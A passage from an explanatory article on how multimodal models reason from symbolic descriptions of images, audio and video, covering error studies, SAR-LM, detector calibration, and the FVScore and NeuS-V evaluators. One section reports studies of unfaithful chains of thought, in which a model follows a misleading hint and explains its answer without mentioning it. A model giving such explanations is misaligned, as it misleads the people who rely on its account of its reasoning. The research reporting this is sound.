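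| Gemma-3 27B | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.2 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 52.2 |

Most models lost a few points when they worked from their own descriptions, as Xu and colleagues would expect, but Gemini gained. Models scored higher with human descriptions than with the diagram in nine of the ten comparisons. Words can therefore convey the information these problems require, and the losses come mainly from poor descriptions. The same may not be true of photographs, which are harder to put into words than diagrams. A person who describes a diagram well may also be doing some of the reasoning.

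Image descriptions are also more useful when the task guides them. When the models were given the question before describing the diagram, four of the five did better on the physics problems with their own description than with the diagram itself. The traffic example depends on this guidance, because a general description of a street is unlikely to mention the absence of a parking sign. LogiCAM finds such facts by processing the rules before the image. A system with a solver could do the same, and Prism, described earlier, already uses the question to guide the description.

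When a solver produces the answer, only facts in the description can affect it. LogiCAM's chain may leave out facts that affect the answer, because GPT-4.1 still has the image and can use details that it never writes down. *Seeing with You* (2026) reports a related problem from training. If the answering model gets both an image and a description too early, it tends to ignore the description and work from the image. The researchers therefore first trained it on descriptions alone, although they agree that some geometric relations are hard to express in words.

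### Where written reasoning goes wrong

Xu and colleagues examined 100 cases for each of three systems to find out what had gone wrong. The most common error was failing to relate the image correctly to the text, for example by linking "the red triangle" in a rule to the wrong object. This accounted for about 70% of errors overall (74% for GPT-4.1, 67% for LogiCAM and 63% for InternVL). GPT-4.1 misapplied a logical rule in only 9% of cases. LogiCAM relied on common sense where it needed a formal rule in 13% of cases, so choosing between the two is a separate weakness.

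Other studies also trace most errors to steps before the logical reasoning, though they categorize the errors differently. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, attribute over 80% of the errors in logic puzzles to wrong reasoning about visual information. They also split problems into smaller questions, only some of which need the picture. Models did about 20% worse on the questions that need the picture than on the others, and scores on those questions better predicted whether a model would solve the whole problem.

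Jin and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after written steps for 14 models without special training in long reasoning. Writing the steps improved accuracy by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images. It lowered accuracy by 4.8% on counting objects and by 4.6% on locating the object that a phrase describes. On logic puzzles, larger models tended to improve and smaller ones to get worse. Asking for a written chain can therefore change the answer, even when the chain is meant only as an explanation.

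Jin and colleagues also found that as a chain gets longer, models recheck their reading of the image less and less but keep rechecking their arguments. When the researchers hid the decisive part of an image behind a mosaic, the models' responses contained more expressions of doubt but rarely a refusal to answer. Such a chain would look cautious to a reader, even though its answer had no basis in the image.

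The models in that study include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested the newer Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL on visual puzzles that take several moves. Apart from Gemini 3, the models could not reliably beat chance even at the easiest level of most tasks. The researchers conclude that the models often fail at identifying a single valid move from the picture, before they need any long chain of reasoning.

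### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Even a correct chain can be unfaithful, like the rationale about the courier's uniform. One test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) applies this test to medical VLMs and notes that earlier work on multimodal chains improved how models write out their reasoning but did not test whether the answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues report no such test for LogiCAM either. One could replace "driving straight is not allowed" with its opposite after the first pass and see whether LogiCAM's later conclusions change accordingly.

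Another test alters the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph. For each possible answer k, the researchers compare the model's probability before the edit (p_k) with its probability after it (q_k) and calculate the total shift:

shift = ½ · Σ over all k of |p_k − q_k|

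If three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the edit and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after it, the shift is ½ · (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. Another model checks whether the explanation mentions the object. Explanations that name what matters should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a large shift. The final score is the correlation between shift and mention over thousands of image pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

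For eight open VLMs, the average correlation was 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other when the model wrote its chain before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when it answered first and explained afterwards. The later explanations scored higher, which is surprising because only a chain written before the answer can have helped to produce it. Their higher scores mean that they more often name an object that mattered, not that they show how the model reached its answer.

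Part of the difference may also be noise. In a control with one of the models, the editor processed 500 images without removing anything. When the chain was written first, the answers shifted by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When the answer came first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Shifts unrelated to the removed object weaken the correlation, and they made up a larger share of the total when the chain came first. Even so, the correlations are low for both kinds of explanation.

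*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on combining an image with a text. It tests VLMs on scenes with coloured polygons and adds hints that favour a wrong answer. A hint can be a mark in the image, a sentence, or both. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided shape purple without a hint. With a misleading mark, it called the shape red and explained this as if it had seen the colour.

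They kept the 50 scenes that this model got right without a hint. With the mark alone, it chose the wrong answer in 44 of them, and in 40 its explanation didn't mention the mark. With a misleading sentence added as well, it chose the wrong answer in 49. Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the sentence, three mentioned only the mark, and six mentioned neither. By the usual measure of openness, which counts any mention of a hint, the explanations improved a great deal, even though the model gave more wrong answers and most of its explanations still left out the mark in the image.

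These numbers are small and come from a small model, and other models behaved differently. With the mark alone, Qwen3.5-9B followed it in only eight of 48 scenes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the visual evidence and any hints. On 40 scenes with both hints, Qwen2.5-VL had given six wrong answers without mentioning a hint. With the new prompt, it mentioned a hint every time it was wrong, but it still chose the wrong answer in 39 scenes.

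## Turning sound into symbols: SAR-LM

Statements about sound are harder to check than statements about pictures, because a recording takes time to play and several sounds may overlap. *SAR-LM* (Taheri, Ma and Benetos, 2025) presented a system that first writes down what a recording contains. A language model then answers questions from the written record alone, as in Prism, which works on images. Only the record is symbolic, and no executor applies rules to it.

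*From Visual to Acoustic Question Answering* (Abdelnour, Salvi and Rouat, 2019) presents an earlier test, modelled on CLEVR, that had everything a fully symbolic system would need. The test's software assembles scenes from notes played on five instruments and stores each note's instrument, pitch, loudness, brightness and position. It also builds each question from a program, as CLEVR does. One question is which note the flute plays after the loud, bright D. But the two networks that Abdelnour and colleagues tested received neither the list of notes nor the program. They treated a spectrogram, a plot of a sound's frequencies over time, as a picture. The better network answered 90.3% of the questions correctly after training on 35,000 scenes, but no more than 58.0% after training on 7,000.

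### Six programs write the record

SAR-LM uses six existing programs, most of them neural networks:

| Program | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|
| PANNs | sound events with times, such as footsteps or laughter |
| Whisper | a transcript of the speech |
| DAWN Transformer | the emotion in the speech |
| MT3 | notes with pitch, timing and instrument |
| Chordino | the sequence of chords |
| Musicnn | tags for genre or timbre |

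DAWN Transformer estimates how pleasant, excited and dominant a voice sounds, and SAR-LM converts the three numbers into an emotion label. What the record includes also depends on what PANNs detects. If it detects speech, SAR-LM adds the transcript and the emotion, and if it detects music, SAR-LM adds the notes, chords and tags. A single missed detection can therefore leave all the speech or music details out of the record.

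The prompt for the language model consists of four pieces of text, one after the other:

P = M ‖ F ‖ Q ‖ I

M is general information such as the length of the clip, F is the set of entries from the six programs, Q is the question with its possible answers, and I is the instruction to choose exactly one. Here is an invented record for a 12-second clip:

| Entry | Source |
|---|---|
| Length: 12 seconds | metadata |
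| 0.5–1.5 s: doorbell | PANNs |
| 3.0–5.0 s: footsteps | PANNs |
| 6.0–9.0 s: speech | PANNs |
| "Oh great, another parcel." | Whisper |
| Emotion: angry | DAWN Transformer |

Suppose the question is how the speaker feels about the parcel, and the options are pleased, annoyed, frightened and curious. The words alone suggest "pleased", but the emotion label points to "annoyed". A good language model will probably recognize the sarcasm and choose "annoyed".

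As with Prism's descriptions, a reader can check the record but not how the language model weighed the emotion label against the words. A written rule such as "if the words are positive and the voice is angry, the speaker is annoyed" would show this. Taheri and colleagues don't report whether deleting an entry, such as the emotion label, changes the answers.

SAR-LM can also have a language model rewrite the record as a short paragraph, or caption, before the question comes in. The caption is easier to read, but the neural network that writes it may change the facts. Taheri and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-Omni for this step, but it often invented details, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

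### Scores for speech, environmental sound and music

MMAU is a test with multiple-choice questions about speech, music and environmental sound. On its public set of 1,000 questions, Taheri and colleagues compared different inputs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Qwen3-30B, an open language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model that answers | Input | Sound | Music | Speech | Overall |
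|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | the audio itself | 80.18 | 72.46 | 83.18 | 78.6 |
| Gemini | record | 73.27 | 64.97 | 82.28 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 | record | 69.37 | 56.59 | 73.87 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 | record, entries chosen by Gemini | 72.67 | 57.78 | 73.87 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 | caption written from the record | 69.67 | 58.38 | 71.77 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 | caption written from the audio | 68.17 | 62.28 | 69.97 | 66.8 |

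Gemini scored about five points lower overall when given the record instead of the audio clip. Its scores fell by about seven points each on environmental sound and music, but by less than one on speech. The transcript and emotion label seem to contain most of the information needed to answer MMAU's speech questions.

On speech, Qwen3 scored about four points higher with the record than with a caption written from the audio, but it scored nearly six points lower on music, so the totals were almost equal. Taheri and colleagues say that letting Gemini choose the entries gave consistent gains. But when they combined this selection with captions written from the record, the total fell slightly, from 66.6% to 66.3%. With 1,000 questions, differences of this size may be due to chance.

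On MMAR, a test of multi-step reasoning, SAR-LM with Gemini scored 69.3%, compared with 65.6% for the best earlier result that Taheri and colleagues list. It did better on speech and music but worse on environmental sound (52.73% against 61.21%). Much of this performance probably comes from Gemini, since Qwen3 scored only 54.9% on MMAR with symbolic features. On OmniBench, where the questions also require a picture, SAR-LM scored only 38.7% and trailed the best earlier results by 5 to 31 points in every category. The paper describes no symbolic record for the pictures.

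### Two sounds that PANNs missed

Taheri and colleagues trace one of SAR-LM's wrong answers to PANNs. The task was to give the order of the sounds in a clip, which were a light switch, boiling water, a doorbell and a ticking clock, in that order. SAR-LM got it wrong both with the record and with a caption made from it. PANNs had failed to detect the switch and the water, so the language model had no information about when they occurred. A captioner that received the audio got the order right.

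An end-to-end model would have produced no such record. But the record alone wasn't enough to find the fault, because it doesn't show which sounds were missed. The researchers also knew the correct answer, which named the missing sounds, whereas an ordinary user would have had to listen to the clip. The paper gives only this one example, so it doesn't show how often each of the six programs causes an error. It also doesn't report testing the diagnosis by adding the two sounds by hand to see whether the language model then answered correctly.

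### When a detector's score becomes a fact

*Audio Question Answering with GRPO-Based Fine-Tuning and Calibrated Segment-Level Predictions* (Gibier, Celton and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler record that contains only sound events. Each entry gives the event's name, start time and end time, such as "Doorbell_0.5_1.5". Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, reads the list and the question and outputs one letter. Its training rewarded correct letters, much as the training of NS-VQA's question parser rewarded correct answers. The prompt forbids explanations, so the event list is the only part of the process that a user can read.

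The entries come from BEATs, a neural network that gives each of 447 kinds of sound a score between 0 and 1 for every short segment of the clip. If the score reaches a threshold, the sound enters the list as a fact. Using the same threshold for every sound makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a sound scored 0.6 is present in 60% of such segments. BEATs was poorly calibrated. When its average score for male speech was 0.6, a man was speaking in over 80% of the segments. For other kinds of sound, such as "mechanisms", its scores were too high.

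Suppose a detector gives speech a score of 0.4 in 100 segments, 70 of which contain speech. In another 100 segments it gives an engine a score of 0.6, but only 20 contain an engine. With a threshold of 0.5, the list omits speech and includes the engine every time, which makes 70 omissions and 80 false entries. Calibration changes the speech score to 0.7 and the engine score to 0.2, so the same threshold now includes speech and omits the engine. This leaves 30 false entries and 20 omissions. The number of errors falls from 150 to 50, although the detector itself has not improved.

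Gibier and colleagues calibrate the likelihood ratio LR, which is how many times more probable the observed audio is if the sound is present than if it is absent. They fit a separate correction for each class and then combine the result with π, the share of segments that contain the sound in their training data:

P(sound is present) = LR · π / (LR · π + 1 − π)

With LR = 9, a sound that occurs in 10% of segments has a probability of 0.5, but one that occurs in 1% of segments has a probability of only 0.083. The same strength of evidence can therefore be enough for a common sound but not for a rare one. For the same reason, a detector calibrated on street recordings may be wrong about kitchen recordings.

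SAR-LM sets the threshold at 0.1 because this gave the best score on the competition's development questions. A calibrated probability of 0.1 means that the sound is absent nine times out of ten. The list presents such a sound in the same form as one that is almost certain, without showing the probability to the language model or the user. A low threshold may help the language model, which can ignore implausible entries, but it makes the list less reliable as an explanation.

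With calibration, the trained system's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.0% on questions about the timing of sounds and from 64.2% to 67.5% on complex questions. It fell from 51.8% to 50.4% on a third group of questions, mostly about marine mammals. Gibier and colleagues note that BEATs has no classes for these animals, so calibration could not help.

### Right answers without the recording

Gibier and colleagues also trained the language model on the questions and answer options alone, without any event list. It correctly answered 51.8% of the marine mammal questions, 49.7% of the timing questions and 65.1% of the complex ones. Weighted by the number of questions, its average was about 60.1%, compared with 62.6% for the full system. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the audio, scored 52.5%.

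The event list therefore added only about 2.5 points. A model can evidently answer many of the questions by eliminating unlikely options, so a correct answer shown beside a list of events is weak evidence that the list led to it. The same doubt applies to SAR-LM, because Taheri and colleagues don't report how well Gemini does on MMAU with no record.

The competition was part of DCASE, an annual series of challenges in sound recognition. In the official 2025 ranking, Gibier and colleagues' system averaged 55.97% and came fifth of nine teams. The winner, a larger model that takes the audio directly, averaged 73.74%.

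For 2026, the organizers tried to remove questions that don't require listening. According to *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026), they tested models with silent audio, checked whether a language model could find the answer by common sense, and had people review the questions. The best of 14 teams scored 58.33% on the remaining 3,000 questions, according to the DCASE results. The questions differ from those of 2025, so the drop in the top score doesn't measure how much earlier systems relied on guessing.

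### A solver for music

Chords and melodies follow exact definitions, so a system for music can replace the language model's reasoning with an executor, an ordinary program that computes the answer. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) tested this by adapting Logic-LM. A multimodal model transcribes the notes from audio, and the executor computes the answer from the transcription.

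In one task, the program has to name a chord. A major chord has notes four and seven semitones above the lowest one, and a minor chord has notes three and seven semitones above it. If the model writes the notes as 60, 64 and 67, where each step of 1 is a semitone, the program returns "major". If the model wrongly writes the middle note as 63, the program returns "minor". If it writes 65, the notes fit none of the four chord types in the test.

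Gemini 2.5 Pro and the program together identified all 44 chords correctly when the input was MIDI, a digital format that lists the notes. With audio recordings and no worked examples, they got 18.18% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model got 47.73% when it answered directly from the audio. The program can't correct a badly written or misheard list of notes, but a model that answers directly can still make a good guess. The published version, *LLMs can read music, but struggle to hear it* (2026), reports the same contrast between MIDI and audio. Newer models may transcribe music better.

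A second task asks whether two recordings contain the same melody in different keys. Carone and colleagues print part of one transcription by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's notes | 55, 51, 55, 58, 51, 55 | 59, 55, 59, 62, 55, 59 |
| True notes | 67, 72, 67, 65, 67, 70 | 71, 76, 71, 69, 71, 74 |

In both rows, each note in the second recording is four semitones higher than the corresponding note in the first, so a program that compared these notes would correctly conclude that the melodies match. But all of Gemini's notes are wrong, and its melody goes down where the real one goes up. If the rest of the transcription followed the same pattern, the derivation would be valid and faithful, and its conclusion would be correct, even though the transcription was wrong.

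### What the record leaves out

*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) divides the information in sound into words, vocal cues such as intonation and stress, and environmental sounds. SAR-LM partly covers each kind. Its emotion label can capture the sarcasm about the parcel, but SAR-LM loses the stress on a single word. "I didn't say he took it" means something different depending on whether the speaker stresses "I", "say" or "he", but the transcript is the same each time.

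Overlapping sources cause a different problem. If two people talk at once and one of them is angry, the record may contain the words and the label "angry" without showing who is angry. None of the six programs assigns words to speakers. PANNs can list several simultaneous sounds, but a quiet one may be missing, as the light switch was.

The notes and chords also omit most of the timbre, the quality that distinguishes a warm violin tone from a scratchy one. Musicnn's tags restore only a little of it. Carone and colleagues note that tiny variations in timing, articulation and expression are lost too. These losses may explain part of SAR-LM's weakness on music, although transcription errors could have the same effect.

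Sounds outside the label set are lost even when they are loud and clear. For example, BEATs can only omit a whale's call or give it another label. As with descriptions of images, this matters only if the question depends on the lost sounds, but the programs write the record before the question is known.

### Models that hear the audio while they reason

A model that takes audio directly has no fixed list of labels, but it can still make mistakes about sounds in its written reasoning. Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, measured these mistakes on MMAR. Gemini 3 Pro described each clip and then compared the description with the sounds that a model mentioned in its reasoning. These are some of the results, in percent:

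| Model | Mentioned sounds that weren't in the clip | Mentioned sounds that were real but misused | Necessary sounds left out | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 29.61 | 28.69 | 57.37 | 55.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.27 | 15.96 | 33.24 | 66.30 |
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 23.77 | 11.25 | 21.49 | 67.50 |
| MPAR²-7B | 23.14 | 7.74 | 30.59 | 60.32 |

Qwen2.5-Omni answered more than half of the questions correctly while leaving out more than half of the sounds it needed, so many of its right answers must have come with incomplete reasoning. The measurements depend on Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions, which may miss sounds, so some of the "invented" sounds may have been real. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 changed the results by at most 2.1%.

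Mao, Ma and colleagues trained MPAR², a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, to describe the relevant sounds, then split the question into smaller ones, and finally review its reasoning. The trained model left out far fewer necessary sounds, but its accuracy on MMAR rose by only about five points. The researchers suggest that the model's limited logical ability kept this gain small.

They also found that four open models made more mistakes about sounds, and gave more wrong answers, as their reasoning got longer, while two commercial models remained stable. Length may not be the cause, because models tend to write more about difficult questions. SAR-LM's record doesn't change while the language model reasons, and software could check every sound mentioned in the reasoning against that record.

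## Checking a video against a text and its sound: FVScore

A sound record like SAR-LM's can list a doorbell at 0.5 seconds, but showing whether anybody pressed the button at that moment requires a record of the picture on the same timeline. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds such a record to judge videos that an AI model has generated from a written prompt. It gives each video four scores: how well it matches the prompt, how physically plausible it is, how consistent its people and objects stay, and how well its sound matches the picture. It also writes a report on what went wrong and when.

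The report explains FVScore's scores. It can't explain why the generator made a mistake, because FVScore receives only the prompt and the finished video. The "F" in the name stands for faithfulness, meaning the video's faithfulness to the prompt and to everyday physics, not the faithfulness of an explanation.

### A guard, a badge and a door

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt requires a guard to tap a badge to enter a corridor, but in the video the door opens slightly too early. Evaluators that judge a video as a whole often notice that the guard goes in but may miss the wrong order. Here is a possible timeline, with invented times and an invented beep:

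| Time | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.2 s | a guard walks up to a closed door | footsteps |
| 3.2 s | the door starts to open | |
| 3.6 s | the badge touches the reader | beep |
| 4.5 s | the guard enters the corridor | footsteps |

FVScore first uses a multimodal language model, by default Gemini 3 Flash, to split the prompt into propositions such as "The guard taps the badge". The model assigns each proposition a temporal operator, which specifies when the proposition has to hold, and a tool for checking it.

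In the second step, FVScore builds the record. It samples still images, called keyframes, and the model draws up a fixed vocabulary for them, such as "open" and "closed" for a door. The model then describes each keyframe as a scene graph, a list of the objects with their states and relations. Because every graph uses the same words, ordinary software can detect that the door went from "closed" to "open". Audio tools add the speech and other sounds with their start and end times.

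Next, FVScore adds requirements that the prompt doesn't state. The language model receives the changes between keyframes and writes physical rules. Some rules must hold throughout the video, such as that the number of objects stays constant. Causal rules require a cause to be present when its effect occurs. Others require a process to finish; for example, a falling object must land. The model can also add rules about plausible appearance, layout and sounds. Fixed templates then require each object to keep its identity and each detected sound to fit the picture.

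In the fourth step, neural networks or queries to the scene graphs check each proposition. This produces a series of confidences between 0 and 1 along the timeline, which the temporal operator reduces to one score. For the guard, the results might look like this:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guard taps the badge | prompt (Eventually) | holds at 3.6 s |
| The guard enters the corridor after tapping | prompt (Until) | holds at 4.5 s |
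| The door opens only when a badge touches the reader | unstated, causal rule | fails at 3.2 s |
| The guard looks like the same person throughout | unstated, template | holds |
| The beep fits the picture while it lasts | unstated, template | holds at 3.6 s |

The video meets both requirements from the prompt. Only the causal rule, which nobody wrote down, reveals the mistake.

In the last step, calibration, the language model discards propositions whose violation people wouldn't notice or care about. FVScore then averages the remaining scores in each of the four areas, and the model writes the report, with times in seconds. The process takes about 23 calls to the language model per video. Only the graph queries, the temporal operators and the averages run as ordinary software.

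Do and colleagues write that FVScore can reliably catch the early door, but they give no times or scores for this example. Suppose one keyframe, at 3.0 seconds, shows the door closed and the badge in the guard's hand, and the next, at 4.0 seconds, shows the door open and the badge on the reader. The scene graphs then contain both changes but not their order. FVScore's instructions for causal rules also allow the cause to be in the same or a neighbouring frame, so this door could pass. The order is visible only in the video between the keyframes, where a neural network has to judge it.

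### Always, Eventually and Until

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. In their strict form, the three that FVScore uses have these definitions:

- "Always A" is true if A holds at every moment.
- "Eventually A" is true if A holds at one moment or more.
- "A Until B" is true if B holds at some moment and A holds at every moment before that.

In the guard's video, "the door is closed Until the badge touches the reader" is false, because the door is already open between 3.2 and 3.6 seconds.

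Operators can also have time limits. *Temporal Specification Guidance for Text-to-Video Generation* (2026) gives this example, in which G means Always, F means Eventually, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the video:

G[0, 1] drone and F[0.5, 1] (flare or stranded hiker)

A drone must be visible throughout, and a flare or a hiker must appear in the second half. FVScore has similar time windows and also allows deadlines, such as opening a door within two seconds of the bell. It tolerates deviations of 0.1 seconds.

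FVScore uses Until mainly to express that one event comes after another, which differs from the strict definition. In one of its built-in examples, a cat jumps onto a table and then knocks over a glass, and FVScore links the two events with Until. Under the strict definition, the cat would have to be on the table from the start of the video.

### Strict logic in NeuS-V

*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces an earlier system, NeuS-V, which uses strict temporal logic. Language models translate the prompt into formulas, and a VLM then estimates how likely each statement is to be true in each short run of frames.

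From these estimates, software builds an automaton, a network of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Each moment has one state for every combination of true and false statements. The probability of a state is the product of the confidences c for its true statements and 1 − c for its false ones. If the VLM gives 0.9 to "the door is open" and 0.2 to "the badge is on the reader", the four states have these probabilities:

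| | Badge on reader | Badge elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Door closed | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the video, as a path through these states, satisfies the formula. The number of states doubles with every added statement, so five statements need 32 states per moment. *NeuS-QA* (2025) applies the same kind of automaton to questions about long videos, and *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses one to produce feedback for improving generated videos.

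The model checker's calculation is exact, but the formula can be wrong. One of the paper's sample prompts describes the sun shining until clouds gather, "and then rain begins to fall". The formula requires sun until clouds, and rain at some point. A video in which it rains only before the clouds gather could satisfy this, because the formula doesn't require the rain to come after the clouds. Another prompt is about a dog that barks until someone throws a ball, but one of its four printed formulas requires a clock on a mantelpiece with a fireplace beneath it, which is probably left over from a different example.

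The second problem comes from multiplying confidences. In NeuS-V's automaton, the probabilities for one moment don't depend on the moment before, so the probability of "Always A" is the product of A's confidences at every moment. If the VLM's confidence is 95% for each frame, the result over 20 frames is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36. Over 40 frames it is about 0.13. A longer video therefore gets a lower probability even if the confidence for each frame is the same.

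"Eventually" has the opposite problem. Suppose a badge tap never happens, but the VLM gives it a confidence of 0.05 in every frame. Over 20 frames, the calculated probability of at least one tap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Over 40 frames, it rises to about 0.87. NeuS-V adjusts the VLM's confidences beforehand to limit false detections, which should reduce this effect.

Multiplying the frame probabilities would be right if the VLM's errors in different frames were independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same. If the VLM's confidence is below 1 because the badge might be a phone, the same ambiguity is present in every frame. The VLM is then either right about all 20 frames or wrong about all of them, and the probability of "Always" is 0.95, not 0.36. For real videos, the probability is presumably somewhere in between.

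Finally, NeuS-V converts each probability into a rank among the probabilities for a large sample of videos, and averages the ranks for its four formulas. A final score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the video has a 70% chance of satisfying the prompt.

### One bad frame in twenty

FVScore avoids the long products. It checks each proposition separately and uses softer operators. Always takes the average confidence, Eventually takes the highest, and Until takes the lowest confidence that the first event holds or occurs before the second. Here is what different ways of calculating Always would give for "the door is closed":

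| Confidences | Multiplied | Averaged | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 in each of 20 frames | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 in each of 40 frames | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 19 frames, 0 in one frame | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 frames, 0 in 10 frames | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The average no longer depends on the length of the video. But FVScore gives the same score to a door that looks closed in every frame, with a little doubt, and to one that is certainly open in one frame, even though "always closed" is false in the second case. FVScore's Always measures how much of the time a statement holds, which is closer to "mostly".

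Averaging may be the better measure for judging films, because viewers are unlikely to notice a single odd frame, and the oddity may be the detector's mistake. It is a bad way to check a security rule, such as one requiring a door to stay closed, because even a brief opening is a breach. Do and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can give too little weight to a brief but catastrophic violation, and they suggest operators that take severity into account.

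Taking the lowest value, as NePTune does for "for every", would keep the strict meaning without multiplying many values together, but one misread frame would then decide the result. FVScore also averages over propositions, which dilutes a violation a second time. A video that completely breaks one of ten physical rules and satisfies the other nine still scores 0.9 for plausibility.

### Agreement with people

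Do and colleagues created a test called FVBench because existing ones rarely contain deadlines, exceptions or sound cues. Each of its 200 prompts has at least one time limit, several connected requirements and a requirement about sound. Two generators, Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, made one video per prompt, for a total of 400. Two annotators agreed on scores between 0 and 1 for each video, and a third reviewed them. The table shows how strongly the automatic scores correlate with these ratings:

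| Score | Best rival in the main comparison | FVScore without calibration | FVScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.408 (VQQA) | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Consistency | 0.237 (Multi-Agent Debate) | 0.364 | 0.441 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.294 (VISTA) | 0.326 | 0.558 |
| Match of sound and picture | 0.239 (VISTA) | 0.657 | 0.678 |

VQQA asks questions derived from the prompt, VISTA uses a jury of specialized agents, and Multi-Agent Debate has several copies of a model argue until they agree on a score. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, as FVScore did, so the differences come from the methods. Still, a correlation of 0.678 accounts for less than half of the variation in the human ratings.

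The same team designed FVScore and FVBench, and FVBench's prompts follow the temporal patterns that FVScore's operators express. FVScore's lead shrinks or disappears on public tests, which have simpler prompts. On EvalCrafter, FVScore reached 0.734 on prompt match, against 0.700 for VISTA, but VISTA did slightly better on consistency (0.594 against 0.578). On VideoFeedback, VideoScore2, an evaluator trained on human ratings, beat FVScore on prompt match by 0.582 to 0.564.

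NeuS-V also did best on its designers' own test. Sharan and colleagues report correlations between 0.48 and 0.62 for videos from four generators, with prompts written around words such as "always" and "until". In the tests by Do and colleagues, NeuS-V's correlations ranged from 0.151 to 0.263, and doubling the number of frames lowered them to about 0.1 on two of the tests. This drop is consistent with a score that multiplies more numbers together as frames are added.

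FVScore's results also depend on the language model. With Qwen3.8-Omni instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its correlation for sound and picture was 0.462. With Qwen3.5-27B, its correlation for the match with the prompt was 0.273, well below VQQA's with Gemini.

### What each part contributes

To see which parts matter, Do and colleagues changed one at a time and left out calibration. These are the correlations with human ratings:

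| Version | FVBench, prompt | FVBench, plausibility | VideoFeedback, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.550 | 0.326 | 0.558 |
| Neural checks only | 0.441 | 0.312 | 0.503 |
| Scene-graph checks only | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.329 |
| Strict temporal logic | 0.091 | −0.089 | 0.368 |
| Always for every proposition | 0.183 | 0.148 | 0.535 |
| Twice as many frames | 0.520 | 0.344 | 0.557 |
| Four times as many frames | 0.277 | 0.147 | 0.580 |

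Scene graphs alone work badly because a query returns "false" for anything the graph doesn't contain. If the language model omitted the badge from the graph, a query about whether the guard tapped it returns "false" even if the guard did. The neural checks alone perform much closer to the full system and nearly match it on plausibility. Most of FVScore's agreement with people therefore comes from networks whose individual judgements nobody can inspect.

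The operators matter a great deal on FVBench. If a badge tap is visible in one frame out of 20, Eventually gives it a score of 1, but an averaging Always gives it 0.05. On VideoFeedback, whose prompts are simpler, using Always for everything makes little difference. Strict logic may get poor results because people forgive short violations or because the networks make too many mistakes for a strict test, so these results don't prove that its verdicts are wrong.

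Quadrupling the number of frames halved the correlation for the prompt on FVBench, even though averages shouldn't depend on the number of frames. Do and colleagues found that fast motion produces blurred frames in which detectors briefly miss an object. The other operators may add to the problem, since the lowest and highest values tend to become more extreme as frames are added. This is a problem for the badge example, where more closely spaced frames would help establish which event came first.

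They also tried different sets of physical rules. Plausibility had a correlation of 0.188 when FVScore used only rules that must hold throughout, 0.256 with causal rules added, and 0.326 with all the rules.

### Matching a sound to the picture

The largest gain on FVBench was for sound, which many models handle poorly. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo et al., 2026) tested models on videos of mishaps, such as falls, whose sound had been shifted, muted or replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the shift in 46.5% of cases, the silence in 13.4% and the replacement in 18.3%. Qwen3-Omni missed 98% of two-second shifts, which are 20 times as long as FVScore's tolerance for deadlines. The models mostly inferred the sound from the picture, so when somebody fell, they described a thud even if there was none.

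Open models do no better on ordinary synchronization questions. In *AVTrace*, Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) asked five of them whether sound and picture were in sync. All five scored below 55.6%, the score a model would get by always answering "no".

FVScore divides the task so that a model can't guess the sound from the picture. One call receives only the audio and lists the sounds with their times. A second call receives the matching muted clip and the name of the sound, and rates whether the picture fits. For the guard, the second call would get the muted clip from 3.6 seconds and the word "beep". This division may explain much of the gain, though the paper doesn't test it separately. When the prompt mentions sounds, FVScore gives the model in the first call a list of them to look for, which could bias it toward reporting sounds that aren't there.

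Under the instructions, a sound whose source is off screen should get a middling rating, between 0.4 and 0.6, even if it is correct and natural, like a doorbell in the next room.

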